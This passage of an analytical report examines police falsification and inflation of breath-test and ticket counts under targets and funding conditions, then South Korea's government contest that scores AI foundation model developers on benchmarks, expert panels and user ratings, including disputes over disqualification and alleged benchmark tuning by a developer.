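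Greally had wanted the more persistent offenders "held to account decisively". Partridge (2025), in *Fake breath tests are bad. The police response is worse*, argues that deliberate falsification of official records normally justifies dismissal, and that other officers will take a warning to mean that some dishonesty is tolerable. He also called for oversight by the Independent Police Conduct Authority, which had said a month earlier that it would oversee the disciplinary process.

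Better detection has probably done more than the warnings to discourage officers from faking tests in moving cars. The risk has hardly changed for officers who park before faking them, because police have declined to look for the people responsible for the 12,000 extra tests.

### Victoria's faked tests

In 2018, an internal investigation by police in the Australian state of Victoria found that officers had faked 258,000 breath tests over five and a half years, according to Techdirt's *Boys In Blew*, which quotes the Melbourne newspaper The Age. Victoria Police said this was about 1.5% of the tests in that period. Officers had blown into the devices themselves or covered the straw's opening with a finger, and Partridge writes that new recruits picked up the practice as if it were normal.

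The Transport Accident Commission (TAC), the state's accident insurer, helps pay for road policing. It was the first to notice that some tests followed each other too quickly to be believable. New Zealand's police later persuaded WSP to leave out the same kind of evidence. This evidence is more convincing when the gaps between tests are too short for any real checkpoint than when they are merely short.

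Investigators in Victoria blamed the falsified tests on laziness and the need to meet targets. Techdirt describes the targets as quotas that supervisors gave to officers. If that is right, the quotas would have given lazy officers a stronger reason to invent tests. New Zealand's police deny having such quotas.

### Ireland's missing tests

In Ireland, the devices counted tests accurately, but police records overstated the total. The Garda, the national police force, announced in 2017 that its computer system, PULSE, held about 1.46 million more breath tests than the devices had logged since 2009. Officers reported the number of tests after running a checkpoint, so they could give any figure without using a device.

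Garda's *M.A.T./M.I.T. Checkpoint Examination 2017* (2017) assessed how much of this was deliberate inflation. Investigators took a random sample of checkpoints and compared some of the computer records with recordings of related phone calls to the Garda's information centre. They estimated that between 3% and 9% of checkpoints had inflated counts, adding between 106,177 and 318,530 tests, or about seven for each inflated checkpoint.

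Even the higher estimate would explain less than a quarter of the gap. The investigators also found recording errors at 7% to 13% of checkpoints, but could not say how many tests those errors had added or removed. Much of the Irish discrepancy may therefore have come from bad record-keeping, as in Connecticut. But the sample relied partly on recorded calls, so it could easily have missed an officer who lied on the phone.

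Irish officers inflated their breath test counts even though no payment to the Garda is known to have depended on them. This is further evidence that the wish to look productive can be enough to make officers falsify counts.

### Comparing the three countries

| | New Zealand | Victoria | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or inflated tests | 42,678 in 15 months, partly estimated | 258,000 in five and a half years | 106,177 to 318,530, estimated from a sample |
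| Rate | 0.8% of tests | About 1.5% of tests | 3% to 9% of checkpoints |
| Where the false record began | In the device | In the device | In the police computer |
| What exposed it | Location and time | Time between tests | Comparison with the devices' logs |
| Money | $24 million a year depended on police activity | The accident insurer helped pay for the programme | None known to depend on the count |

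Of the three countries, New Zealand tied funding to tests most strictly and had the lowest rate of false tests, but this does not show that conditional funding keeps officers honest. New Zealand's figure leaves out the disputed checkpoint tests, and Ireland's comes from a sample of checkpoints, with a wide margin of error. None of the three inquiries compared officers whose funding depended on the count with similar officers whose funding did not.

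The methods of detection are easier to compare. Ireland's check would have failed in New Zealand and Victoria, because a fake test on a real device appears in the device's log. New Zealand's location rule would have caught few of Victoria's officers if they were sitting at the roadside. Each check worked because it used information that the officers had not thought to falsify. Officers who know about a check can adapt to it, and in New Zealand they can do so by stopping the car before faking a test.

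Both funders still use test counts. In December 2025 the Victorian government announced another A$21.1 million of TAC money for road policing, including A$4.54 million to raise the number of roadside drug tests by 25,000 a year, according to TAC's *Road policing boost to deliver more drug test* (2025). In New Zealand, an NZTA spokesperson defended the targets in November 2025, saying that more enforcement leads to safer roads, while an independent evaluation of the programme was still under way. That may be true of genuine tests, but not of falsified ones, because they don't deter drivers.

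## Statistical studies of officers working to targets

Inquiries like New Zealand's look for officers who invented tests, so they reveal little about the far larger number who did not but may still have worked differently because their work was being counted. Economists and statisticians have looked for such changes in the records of ordinary shifts, most thoroughly at the Washington State Patrol.

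### A target of eight to ten violations a shift

Washington's troopers combine traffic enforcement with other duties, such as attending crashes. The patrol sets a target in each area for the number of violations a trooper should record per shift, usually eight to ten, and judges each trooper on her monthly average. Each offence counts separately, so stopping a speeding driver whose registration has expired can add two violations.

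Union agreements and legal limits on bonuses make it hard for the patrol to pay troopers for meeting the target. But a trooper who keeps missing it may face a conversation with her sergeant, a poor evaluation or a formal improvement plan. In internal surveys, troopers said they were "stressed out" that they would not "get in the right number". When state legislators considered banning quotas, the patrol's leaders argued that they needed some numerical measure to give troopers feedback.

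In a draft from November 2024, Reeves combined troopers' activity records with their schedules and with internal documents on the targets. The data cover about 713,000 shifts between 2010 and September 2018. Troopers recorded an average of 9.1 violations per shift. About six were moving violations such as speeding, and three were non-moving ones such as faulty equipment or missing paperwork. Three shifts in ten included a response to a crash.

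### Troopers who moved to a new area

The patrol sets higher targets where there is more traffic, so a simple comparison between areas would mostly reflect differences in the roads. Reeves therefore followed troopers who transferred from one area to another. For each transfer, he calculated the difference between the old and new targets and tracked the violations the trooper recorded per shift from four months before the move to four months after.

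Troopers bound for areas with higher targets showed no sign of writing more tickets before they moved. After the move, their output changed almost at once and levelled off by the second month. They recorded 0.52 more violations per shift for each extra violation in the target, so a trooper who moved from a target of eight to a target of ten would record about one more per shift. A longer-run comparison gave a larger figure of 0.66.

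Troopers responded more when their target rose than when it fell. They recorded 0.79 more violations for each unit of increase in the target, but only 0.32 fewer for each unit of decrease. This makes sense because a trooper with a higher target has to work harder or fall short, while one with a lower target can carry on as before and beat it.

This design accounts for differences between troopers but not between roads. A trooper who moves to a busier highway will meet more speeders whatever her target is. Where Reeves had no record of an area's target for a given year, he followed the patrol's instructions for setting targets and used the area's average number of violations per shift. For those areas, the estimated target is itself a measure of how many tickets troopers write there, so it would partly predict a trooper's tickets even if targets had no effect. When Reeves checked his estimates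 against recorded targets, they differed by less than 0.1 on average. They are good estimates of the targets, but the figure of 0.52 still mixes the effect of the target with the effect of the road.

### Just missing the target and just making it

Reeves's other test compares troopers who work in the same area. Suppose the target is nine violations a shift, and last month one trooper averaged 8.9 while a colleague averaged 9.1. They are probably much alike, and one snowy afternoon could have reversed their positions, but only the first trooper missed the target. If troopers who narrowly miss are then more likely to meet the next target than those who narrowly succeed, the most likely reason is the miss. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Reeves applied it to troopers whose monthly average was within 1.5 violations of the target, and gave the most weight to those closest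 to it.

| Who is compared | Extra chance of meeting the next target after a near miss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Different troopers | 3.2 percentage points | 1.9 |
| Different troopers, at risk of a second miss in a row | 4.8 points | 2.6 |
| The same trooper in different months | 3.9 points | 1.9 |
| The same trooper, at risk of a second miss in a row | 5.8 points | 2.7 |

The main estimate of 3.2 points is significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. The comparisons of the same trooper in different months are significant at the stricter 5% level. Reeves also repeated the analysis with false targets slightly above and below the real ones and found no gap, which makes a fluke less likely.

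A gap of 3.2 percentage points is small. Out of 100 troopers who had just missed a target, about three more would meet the next one than out of 100 who had just met theirs. But both groups know they have a target, and the comparison leaves out any pressure they share, so the target's whole effect could be much larger. The comparison also doesn't show which group changed. The troopers who missed may have worked harder, or those who succeeded may have relaxed.

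Reeves found that troopers' monthly averages in Washington ran smoothly across the target, rather than bunching just above it as the incentive models predicted. He had to check this because his comparison would fail if troopers could adjust their averages to land just above the target. Weather, traffic and crash calls make a monthly average hard to control precisely. Bunching seems more likely under an agreement like the one in Bay St. Louis, which sets a fixed total for the quarter.

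Reeves did find the predicted rush before a deadline. He looked at what troopers did in the hours after attending a crash, which left them less time to meet the target. Troopers who had narrowly missed the previous target emphasized enforcement more throughout the month, and those who had narrowly met it behaved increasingly like them as the month went on. Troopers far above the target changed less.

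### What the extra violations were

In the models, a trooper who is short of the target turns to the violations that take the least effort. Troopers roughly did this. After a near miss, they recorded more violations per shift, and much of the increase was in non-moving violations. They may also have made more stops, though that estimate is less certain.

The troopers also recorded more violations at each stop. About half of the additional violations were non-moving, compared with a third normally. Once a trooper has pulled a driver over for speeding, writing up an expired registration takes little extra work. The patrol regards expired registration as a minor offence and puts more emphasis on drunk driving, speeding, phone use, seat belts and suspended licences.

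The models also predicted that speeding tickets would cluster where speeders are easy to catch. Reeves could not test whether troopers who were behind on their targets started stopping people for smaller speeding offences, because his data did not include drivers' speeds.

The extra violations per stop, especially the non-moving ones, appear to have fallen more heavily on minority drivers, but the evidence is weak. Reeves found little evidence that safety explained this. Minority drivers as a group had fewer crashes relative to their numbers than white drivers, although Black drivers had more. Troopers who had just missed the target may also have searched minority drivers more often, but those searches were no more likely to find anything illegal. Reeves suggests that troopers expect poorer drivers to contest fewer tickets, which saves the trooper a trip to court. In counties with more poverty,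 drivers did contest a smaller share of their tickets.

All these counts come from troopers' own reports in the patrol's activity records. If a trooper who was behind target had recorded a warning as an infraction, as one did in Connecticut, it would count as extra enforcement in Reeves's data. The prediction about invented entries therefore cannot be tested with this data, and some of the apparent extra effort could be false.

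### Late crash reports and dismissed cases

The target counts violations but not crash reports. A trooper who attends a crash has to clear the road and later write a long report, which an injured driver may need to settle an insurance claim.

The patrol sent troopers who had just missed the target to about as many crashes as those who had just made it, and both groups arrived equally quickly. After a crash, though, those who had missed returned to other recorded activity about 14 minutes sooner. Their less urgent paperwork suffered, as they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to take over a week to file the report. Reeves puts that at an increase of around 4%, which implies that roughly a third of reports took more than a week anyway.

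This supports the prediction that uncounted work gets worse, but the effect is modest. The evidence is also weaker than for the near misses, because Reeves had linked crash reports for only some of the years and compared group averages instead of measuring a jump at the target.

Reeves estimated whether the extra enforcement was worth the delay. If the crashes it prevented were minor, a trooper would need three to seven additional hours of enforcement to make up for one late report, and fewer if they were more serious. He concluded that the trade-off was roughly neutral or slightly harmful, before counting any financial hardship for the drivers who paid the fines.

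Courts also seem to have rejected the extra tickets more often. Reeves could not follow individual tickets to court, so he compared counties. Where troopers concentrated more on enforcement after crashes, courts dismissed a higher share of traffic cases and more often decided that no violation had occurred. This is what would happen if troopers wrote weaker tickets to catch up. But counties also differ in their judges and in how many drivers can afford a lawyer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

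Individual troopers varied widely around these averages. Reeves found that differences between troopers explained 1.7 to 4.1 times as much of the variation in their responses to crashes as differences between areas did. Some troopers wrote many tickets without neglecting other work, while others responded to the same target by concentrating on enforcement.

### New York's ticket race

New York State bans ticket quotas, but police supervisors in New York City can still consider an officer's past output. Under a system called Quest for Excellence, they assess each officer's productivity on the 7th, 14th and 21st of the month and rate her as effective or ineffective at the end of the month. The supervisors' own managers rate them every quarter.

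Auerbach (2017), in *Does the New York City Police Department Rely on Quotas?*, looked for signs of these dates in parking and traffic tickets from 2014 and 2015. He studied the 81st Precinct in Brooklyn, where officer Adrian Schoolcraft had secretly recorded a supervisor telling officers how many tickets to write each week. Critics describe a "ticket race", in which supervisors compare officers with their colleagues and continually press those with the fewest tickets to write more, without having to name a number.

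Officers in the precinct wrote 6% more tickets per day in the second half of the month, while the number of crashes stayed about the same. Auerbach then built a model that predicted each officer's daily tickets, allowing for the officer's usual rate, the day of the week, holidays, the month and the number of crashes in the precinct. He also included how far the officer had been ahead of or behind the precinct's median in the previous review period.

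An officer who had been five tickets behind the median wrote tickets at a rate about 10% above average in the next period. One level with the median wrote them at about 20% below average, and one five tickets ahead at about 30% below. A ticket race would produce this pattern.

Other things would produce this pattern too. If output were random, an officer who had an unusually slow week would probably write more tickets the next week without any pressure, an effect called regression to the mean. Auerbach reduced this problem by allowing for each officer's usual rate. But he had no duty rosters, and assumed that anyone who wrote at least one ticket in a month was available every day of it. An officer who took a week's holiday would therefore be counted as working but writing no tickets, and would seem to fall behind her colleagues and then catch up when she came back. Auerbach considered whether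 rotating schedules could explain the pattern and thought they were unlikely to match the review dates regularly, but holidays could have some effect without matching those dates exactly.

The paper also has two smaller problems. The model treats every officer as exactly level at the start of each month, so a slow first week would look like a response to being level. The code published with the paper also compares officers with the precinct's average rather than the median described in the text. The two can be quite different in a precinct where a few officers write a large share of the tickets.

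The monthly pattern may also reflect targets. Ticket writing was higher in March, June and September, when supervisors were approaching their own quarterly ratings. December did not follow this pattern, possibly because of the holidays and an alleged slowdown by officers in late 2014. Holidays would not easily explain why the other three months were high. However, the data cover only two years, so they include each of those months only twice.

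Timing can show that officers' output changes with the review calendar and their recent results, but not whether a supervisor asked for more tickets or whether the drivers deserved them. Washington's near misses are better evidence of a response to a target, because there is no reason for regression to the mean to change suddenly at the exact number the patrol chose.

### What happened when states banned quotas

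At least 22 states have banned or restricted police quotas. If quotas cause officers to write unnecessary tickets, a ban should reduce the number they write. Edwards and Rushin (2024) tested this in *The Effect of Police Quota Laws*, using state highway patrol records. Rhode Island and Tennessee introduced restrictions in 2010, Michigan tightened an existing law that year, and Illinois followed in 2015. Edwards and Rushin compared these states with Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts, Montana, Ohio and Washington, which had no ban.

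The researchers compared how ticketing changed after the bans in states with a ban and in states without one. For example, if tickets rose by two points in the states with a ban and fell by three in the others, the estimated effect of the ban would be five points. This removes national trends, as long as ticketing would have changed equally in both groups without the bans. The ten patrols made about 32.6 million stops over the years studied.

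| Measure | Usual level | Estimated change after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stops ending in a ticket | 44% | Up 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Tickets per county per month | Varies widely by county | Up 54 to 391, depending on the model |
| Stops in which police found contraband (Illinois and Rhode Island only) | About 6 per 1,000 | Up 3 to 5 per 1,000 |

Tickets went up after the bans. The estimates of the monthly count vary so much between models that they are hard to rely on, but the share of stops ending in a ticket rose by a similar amount in every model. Removing Michigan, which already had a weaker law, made little difference.

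The contraband result is more encouraging. Edwards and Rushin call the increase small in practical terms, but it is large compared with the usual level of six per 1,000. Officers may have chosen their stops or searches better once they had less need to fill a quota. The increase does not show that roads became safer, because a driver carrying drugs is not necessarily a dangerous driver.

They also examined about four million pedestrian stops in New York City, where a 2010 law extended the state's quota ban to such stops. The number of stops hardly changed at first and began to fall steeply only around 2012, when thousands of people protested against the city's stop-and-frisk policy and a major lawsuit was under way. No comparable city could show what would have happened without the law.

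The study tests the effect of passing a law against quotas, which may differ from the effect of removing a quota. It does not establish which of the four patrols had quotas before the bans, or whether they dropped them afterwards. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 37% of officers said their department had some kind of ticket or arrest quota, and the great majority of those described it as informal. If a quota was never written down, a supervisor has little to remove when the law changes.

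### How a quota survives a ban

Police managers can also replace a quota with a points system. In Sparta, Illinois, day-shift officers had to earn 82 points a month. A ticket earned two points and a warning one, and court appearances, overtime and other work also earned points. Officers who fell short faced discipline that grew more severe each time. An officer could reach the minimum with 41 tickets or with none, so police chiefs could argue that the system was not a ticket quota.

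The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed and held that the system was illegal because it counted tickets. But the state's law allows departments to evaluate officers by their "points of contact", including stops and arrests, so a city could probably remove tickets from its formula, keep traffic stops and continue much as before. Other states forbid quotas only when they are the sole basis for an evaluation.

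Police departments can compare officers with their colleagues without setting a minimum. In Conway, Arkansas, the police divided each officer's activities by hours worked and rated any result below 0.50 as substandard. In Rockford, Michigan, the police station displayed officers' traffic stops in a hallway. Edwards and Rushin suggest that such comparisons may push officers to do as much as they did under a quota, or more, and that this could explain why tickets rose. This explanation remains a hypothesis because their data do not show which departments adopted points systems or published rankings. They recommend that states follow New Jersey and restrict the publication of officers' figures within a department.

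Rewards can also push officers away from easy arrests. *How Frontline Supervisors Shape Priorities* (Gudgeon, Jordan and Kim, 2026) compares days when Black or Hispanic police lieutenants were likely to be in charge with days when white lieutenants were. Teams under Black and Hispanic lieutenants made fewer low-level arrests, and officers were sent to emergency calls faster. Lieutenants influenced their officers' work by favouring serious arrests over discretionary ones when giving overtime and awards. A law that removes a number from the evaluation form still leaves supervisors this discretion, which they can use well or badly.

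### Do more tickets make roads safer?

Distorted effort might be acceptable if tickets save lives. The effect of tickets on safety is difficult to measure because police write more of them where there are more crashes, so a simple comparison can make enforcement look useless, or even harmful, when it is working. Researchers have therefore looked for times when enforcement changed for reasons other than crashes.

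DeAngelo and Hansen (2014), in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane*, studied Oregon's 2003 budget crisis, when the state laid off about a third of its highway troopers. Road deaths and injuries rose afterwards. Two studies from Massachusetts found that more tickets led to fewer crashes and injuries. Makowsky and Stratmann (2011) looked at towns that wrote more tickets when short of money, and Luca (2015) looked at the surge in tickets during the "Click It or Ticket" campaign.

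Gonçalves and Mello (2023), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, studied the severity of fines instead of the number of tickets. Some highway patrol officers routinely reduce fines and others do not. Drivers who received harsher penalties went on to commit fewer traffic offences and have fewer crashes. But they also found, as Reeves notes, that the riskiest drivers were the least likely to change, which limits what even a well-chosen ticket can achieve.

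The evidence is less consistent for deaths. Luca found fewer crashes and injuries but little sign of fewer deaths. *Traffic Stops Do Not Prevent Traffic Deaths* (Sarode and colleagues, 2021) compared state patrols' stops with road deaths and found no association. This is weaker evidence than that from Oregon's layoffs, because police go where the danger is. The study also covers stops of every kind, and there is no obvious reason why a stop for an expired registration should prevent a fatal crash.

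In a more recent test, Washington's patrol worked in 2025 with the state's highway safety office and a company that analyses driving data from vehicles. They wanted to move from an "output-focused approach, such as issuing citations" to reducing dangerous driving. They chose four dangerous stretches of motorway, counting each direction separately, and planned extra patrols there from mid-June to the end of July. Michelin Mobility Intelligence's *WSP Targeted Enforcement Analysis* (2025) describes the result.

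Most of the extra patrols did not take place. Location data from patrol cars showed that trooper hours fell slightly on the targeted roads, though they fell further on similar comparison roads. Troopers in three of the four districts had an especially large number of crashes to attend, which probably left them little time for anything else.

| From before the campaign to during it | Targeted roads | Comparison roads |
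|---|---|---|
| Change in trooper hours | −0.4% | −8.7% |
| Speed measures with a significant improvement | 9 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Hard braking and acceleration measures with a significant improvement | 0 of 72 | 8 of 72 |

Drivers on the comparison roads, which lost more trooper hours, improved on more measures. This result does not support the idea that the patrols worked. It also does not show that patrols are useless, because the planned experiment barely took place.

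Michelin Mobility Intelligence drew a more favourable conclusion from a separate analysis of individual days. An extra trooper-hour per mile of road was associated with a fall of 5.6 miles per hour in average speed, and speeds were lower with more troopers on 15 of the 16 stretches. The company accepts that this does not prove cause and effect. A crash slows traffic and brings troopers to the scene, so speeds would fall on days with more troopers even if patrols had no effect on drivers. The analysts removed the most disrupted days, about 18% of the total, but days with smaller crashes would remain. One estimate, a fall of 22 miles per hour on a motorway near Bellevue, seems too large to be the effect of patrols alone.

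Taken together, the better-designed studies make it likely that enforcement prevents some crashes and injuries. Its effect on deaths is less clear and probably depends on which drivers officers stop.

### More enforcement and more reward for it

A study of tickets and crashes does not test the effect of rewarding officers for writing tickets. Oregon lost troopers and all the work they did, including parking visibly beside the road and arresting drunk drivers, while a target in Washington changed how the same number of troopers spent their shifts. Even if the average ticket prevents crashes, the additional tickets officers write to meet a target may prevent very few.

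Reeves simulated what would happen if the patrol raised every area's target by one violation a shift. He predicted 9% more violations and 10% fewer crashes, but also a larger gap between white and minority drivers. He predicted that cutting every target by one would reduce violations by 4% and increase crashes by 4%. The patrol did not make either change. The predicted fall in crashes seems optimistic, since Reeves argues that tickets for minor violations probably deter dangerous driving less than speeding tickets do.

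Police in the Massachusetts towns wrote more tickets because the towns needed money, and crashes still fell. This suggests that tickets can improve safety even when officers write them for another reason. Officers who want revenue and officers who want safety may both stop speeders because there are plenty of them.

Raising revenue from fines may still harm other police work. Edwards and Rushin cite a study by Rebecca Goldstein, Michael Sances and Hye Young You, who found that police departments solved fewer violent and property crimes where fines and fees made up more of their revenue. This resembles the late crash reports in Washington, though unsolved crimes are much more serious. But the study compares different departments, and a poor town might both depend on fines and have too few detectives, so the pursuit of fines may not be why fewer crimes were solved.

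### From managers' targets to federal grants

Police managers set the targets in Washington and New York, and the quota bans also applied to managers. The studies show that officers can respond to a count even when no money depends on it, which makes it plausible that grant reporting would have some effect. They do not measure that effect, because none of them compares shifts paid for by a federal grant with ordinary ones.

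Luca's study comes closest to the grant case, because "Click It or Ticket" is one of the campaigns that federal highway safety grants support. But it measures the tickets' effect on safety, not whether the requirement to report them changed which drivers officers stopped.

In at least one documented case, a police chief required tickets on grant-paid patrols. Edwards and Rushin describe an email in which the chief in Windsor, Virginia, told officers to write at least two tickets an hour "while on grant time". He denied having a quota. His minimum was more than twice the average ticket rate on Utah's overtime patrols.

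A researcher could apply Reeves's methods to agreements like the one in Bay St. Louis. She could compare departments that just missed a quarterly minimum with those that just met it, to see whether their tickets in the next quarter were for speeding at dangerous sites or for whatever violations were easiest to find. She could also compare the same officer's tickets on grant-paid and ordinary shifts, in the same places and at the same hours. She would need the officers' original logs, which the states and police departments would have to provide.

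## Public programmes that tie AI developers' funding or permissions to test scores

South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project is the clearest public example of conditional funding for AI developers, because the government scores the teams, adds up the marks and drops the weakest. The team that came fourth out of four in August 2026 lost its government-funded computing power, whereas a Washington trooper who keeps missing her target risks a poor evaluation. Few other public funders give test scores so much influence. Some rules on dangerous AI instead favour developers whose models score low.

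### The South Korean contest

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to their own uses. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT wants one that Korean organisations can train and run without depending on a foreign company. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament. Fifteen groups of companies applied in 2025, ten passed a document review, and the ministry chose the five led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage.

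The ministry planned to evaluate the teams every six months and cut their number from five to four, then three, then two. According to Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*, it wanted a model with 95% of the performance of leading global models. It offered the teams data, help with labour costs and the use of GPUs, the chips that developers need to train large models. Renting 1,000 GPUs for one team for the second half of 2025 cost 31 billion won.

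In both rounds of the Korean programme so far, benchmarks have been worth 40 marks, a panel of outside experts 35 and people who tried the models 25. The police agreement in Bay St. Louis sets a fixed number of tickets, so officers can relax once they reach it. Korean teams have no fixed score at which they can relax, because the pass mark is the score of the lowest-ranked team that gets through.

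### January 2026: two teams out instead of one

Digital Today reported that the first round's 40 benchmark marks came from three sources. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, ran tests of mathematics, knowledge and long documents worth 10 marks, and also checked reliability and safety. Thirteen well-known international benchmarks were worth 20. The last 10 depended on how each team's model compared, on five benchmarks, with a foreign model the team had named as its target.

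LG AI Research came first with 90.2 marks out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. It earned 33.6 marks for benchmarks, 31.6 from experts and all 25 available from users. NC AI had a low benchmark score and was eliminated because it finished outside the top four.

Naver Cloud was in the top four and had done well enough on the benchmarks, but the ministry disqualified it. The rules required each team to design its own model and train its weights, the numbers a model learns, from scratch. Naver had taken the parts of its model that process video and sound from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged. It later explained that it had its own versions of these parts and that the borrowed ones were a small share of the model. The ministry did not take this into account because the evaluation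 had already finished.

At the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the ministry learned about the borrowed weights from Naver's technical report. The experts also examined logs from the teams' training runs, so they did not depend entirely on what each team chose to disclose. Still, a rule that disqualifies a team for something in its own report gives later teams a reason to write vaguer reports. Kan and colleagues add that the government had not originally been clear about what teams could borrow, though Ryu said that Naver had not asked.

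A team could also make it easier to earn the marks for matching a self-chosen target by naming a weaker target, which is a form of selection. Upstage and LG both got 10 out of 10 on this component, and Ryu said some companies had reached 100% or more of their targets' performance. The ministry dropped the component in the second round.

With two teams gone, the ministry held an extra competition for the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff.

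### August 2026: first on the index, last overall

For the second round, the ministry based 25 of the 40 benchmark marks on a single outside measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the other 15 on the NIA's tests. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]* reports this split from the ministry's August 18 briefing. The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models on several benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and combines the results into one score.

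Motif's model scored 47 on the index. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The ministry cut Motif.

The ministry at first published only the names of the three remaining teams, then added the top mark in each category two days later. Motif objected and asked for the details, the other teams agreed, and on August 27 the ministry released every team's marks. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists them. The last column here leaves out the user marks.

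| Team | Index score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Total without users (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 51.5 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 51.8 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 51.7 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 16 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

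The full marks show that the user category was decisive, although Ryu told reporters that the gaps were so small that no one category had been. Without the user marks, Motif would have been second, a tenth of a mark behind Upstage, and LG would have gone out. Removing only the expert marks or only the benchmark marks would have left Motif in last place.

Each surviving team received about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the next six months, up from 768. Renting them costs about 40 billion won per team, so the 3.2 marks between LG and Motif were worth about that much.

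### How 16 index points became four marks

Motif complained about the formula as well as the result. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company objected because its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four marks. The published figures suggest that the ministry divided each index score by four, so a perfect 100 would have earned all 25 marks. The best score by any model at the time was 63, for a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models*.

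The choice of scale could have changed the result. If full marks had required matching the world's best model, Motif would have earned about 18.7 for the index and LG 12.3, and Motif would still have been last by about one mark. If full marks had required matching only the best team in the contest, Motif would have earned 25 and LG 16.5, and Motif would have finished about one mark ahead of LG and stayed in the contest. All three scales give the index the same nominal weight of 25.

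Dividing the index score by four also meant that teams gained little by gaming it. With its other marks unchanged, Motif would have needed about 60 on the index to catch LG, a score level with the best models in the world. Around 3 more marks from the users would have had the same effect. A team that understood the formula would probably have spent its last month improving the website and the tone of the answers.

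The ministry said it had agreed the criteria with the teams and that nobody had objected to the final version. It also defended the emphasis on usability, for which it had raised the experts' allocation from 10 marks to 15. This emphasis is reasonable for a funder that wants people to use the models, because a user's opinion of a model's answers is at least closer to that outcome than an index score, which is an output.

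The user test was not very good, though. Ratings from 49 AI professionals counted for 15 marks and ratings from 185 members of the public counted for 10. Both groups knew which company had made each model, and SK Telecom and LG are household names in South Korea, unlike Motif. Nobody has established how much knowing the companies affected the marks. Kan and colleagues also complain that there is too little information about what the users did with the models, and that expert criteria such as "ecosystem impact" are vague and, they think, favour large companies.

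They call Motif's last place "baffling" because a gap of ten or more points on the index has almost always meant a large difference in ability. Gibbons warned against this kind of argument from past correlation, and the pattern might not hold for a model trained with the index in mind.

The National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which helps run the project, rejected Motif's objection on September 10. The written decision gave no specific reasons, according to 김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, but the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately. Motif had said it would not return for the third round whatever the decision.

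### Had Motif tuned its model for the index?

In July 2026, AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data and methods for fixing a model's weak spots, approached the Korean teams. The teams understood it to be offering higher scores on particular benchmarks. Korean reporters call tuning a model for this purpose "benchmaxxing".

AfterQuery later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model, as reported by 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업*. It advertised the model's results on four benchmarks, two of which were in the index at the time and a third of which had been in an earlier version.

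Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denied that the company had bought the data to raise its score. He said AfterQuery sells examples of many kinds of agent task, which a model carries out in several steps, and that a useful model needs such data. If the model gets better at these tasks, its score rises too. Others in the industry replied that Motif should publish the model's results from before and after it used the data.

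The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to look into the suspicion. The company replied that it had found nothing to establish systematic memorisation or overfitting, where a model learns the test instead of the skill. The ministry accepted this and did not adjust the marks. But an industry source pointed out to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야* that Artificial Analysis sees only the answers a model sends back, not the data its developer trained it on. The company's reply is decent evidence that the model had not memorised answers, but much weaker evidence about effort substitution, since a model that has practised the index's types of task for months will solve new examples without memorised answers.

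The NIA's tests allow a rough comparison. Motif earned 11.9 marks from the index, which leaves 12.7 out of 15 from the NIA. SK Telecom came first on the NIA's tests with 13.4, and LG got roughly 12.8. So Motif was far ahead on the index but at or near the bottom on the government's own tests. Tuning for the index would produce this pattern, but so would an honest focus on coding and agent tasks, because the NIA also tests Korean language, safety and reliability. It would be sensible to check by testing the four teams' models on new agent tasks that are similar to the index's but that none of the teams had seen.

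### What happened to the 95% goal

Money Today reported that, according to the government, a Korean model would have needed to score more than 57 on the index to reach 95% of the leading models' performance. The top score was 63, and 95% of that is nearly 60. Motif had reached 75% of the top score, Upstage 59%, SK Telecom 56% and LG 49%.

The goal therefore had no effect on which teams kept their GPUs. It was a target for the project as a whole, and no single team had to meet it. The ministry cut the team closest to the goal and kept one that was less than halfway to matching the best model. A tournament produces a winner even when every team falls far short of what the funder wanted, and the marks would have been much the same if all four models had been ten points worse.

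The goal also moves. By January, some teams had matched the foreign models they had picked as targets months earlier, but by August their rivals had newer models.

### The third round and a larger programme

The three remaining teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry expects to finish the third evaluation in mid-February. According to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, the ministry was discussing in November whether to hide the company and model names from the users. Ministry officials doubted that this would work, because users can often find out which model they are talking to by asking it. Some of the teams replied that a test in which users might identify the models is still better than one in which they are given the names at the start. One industry source said the talks were heading towards a blind test, but the ministry had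 not decided.

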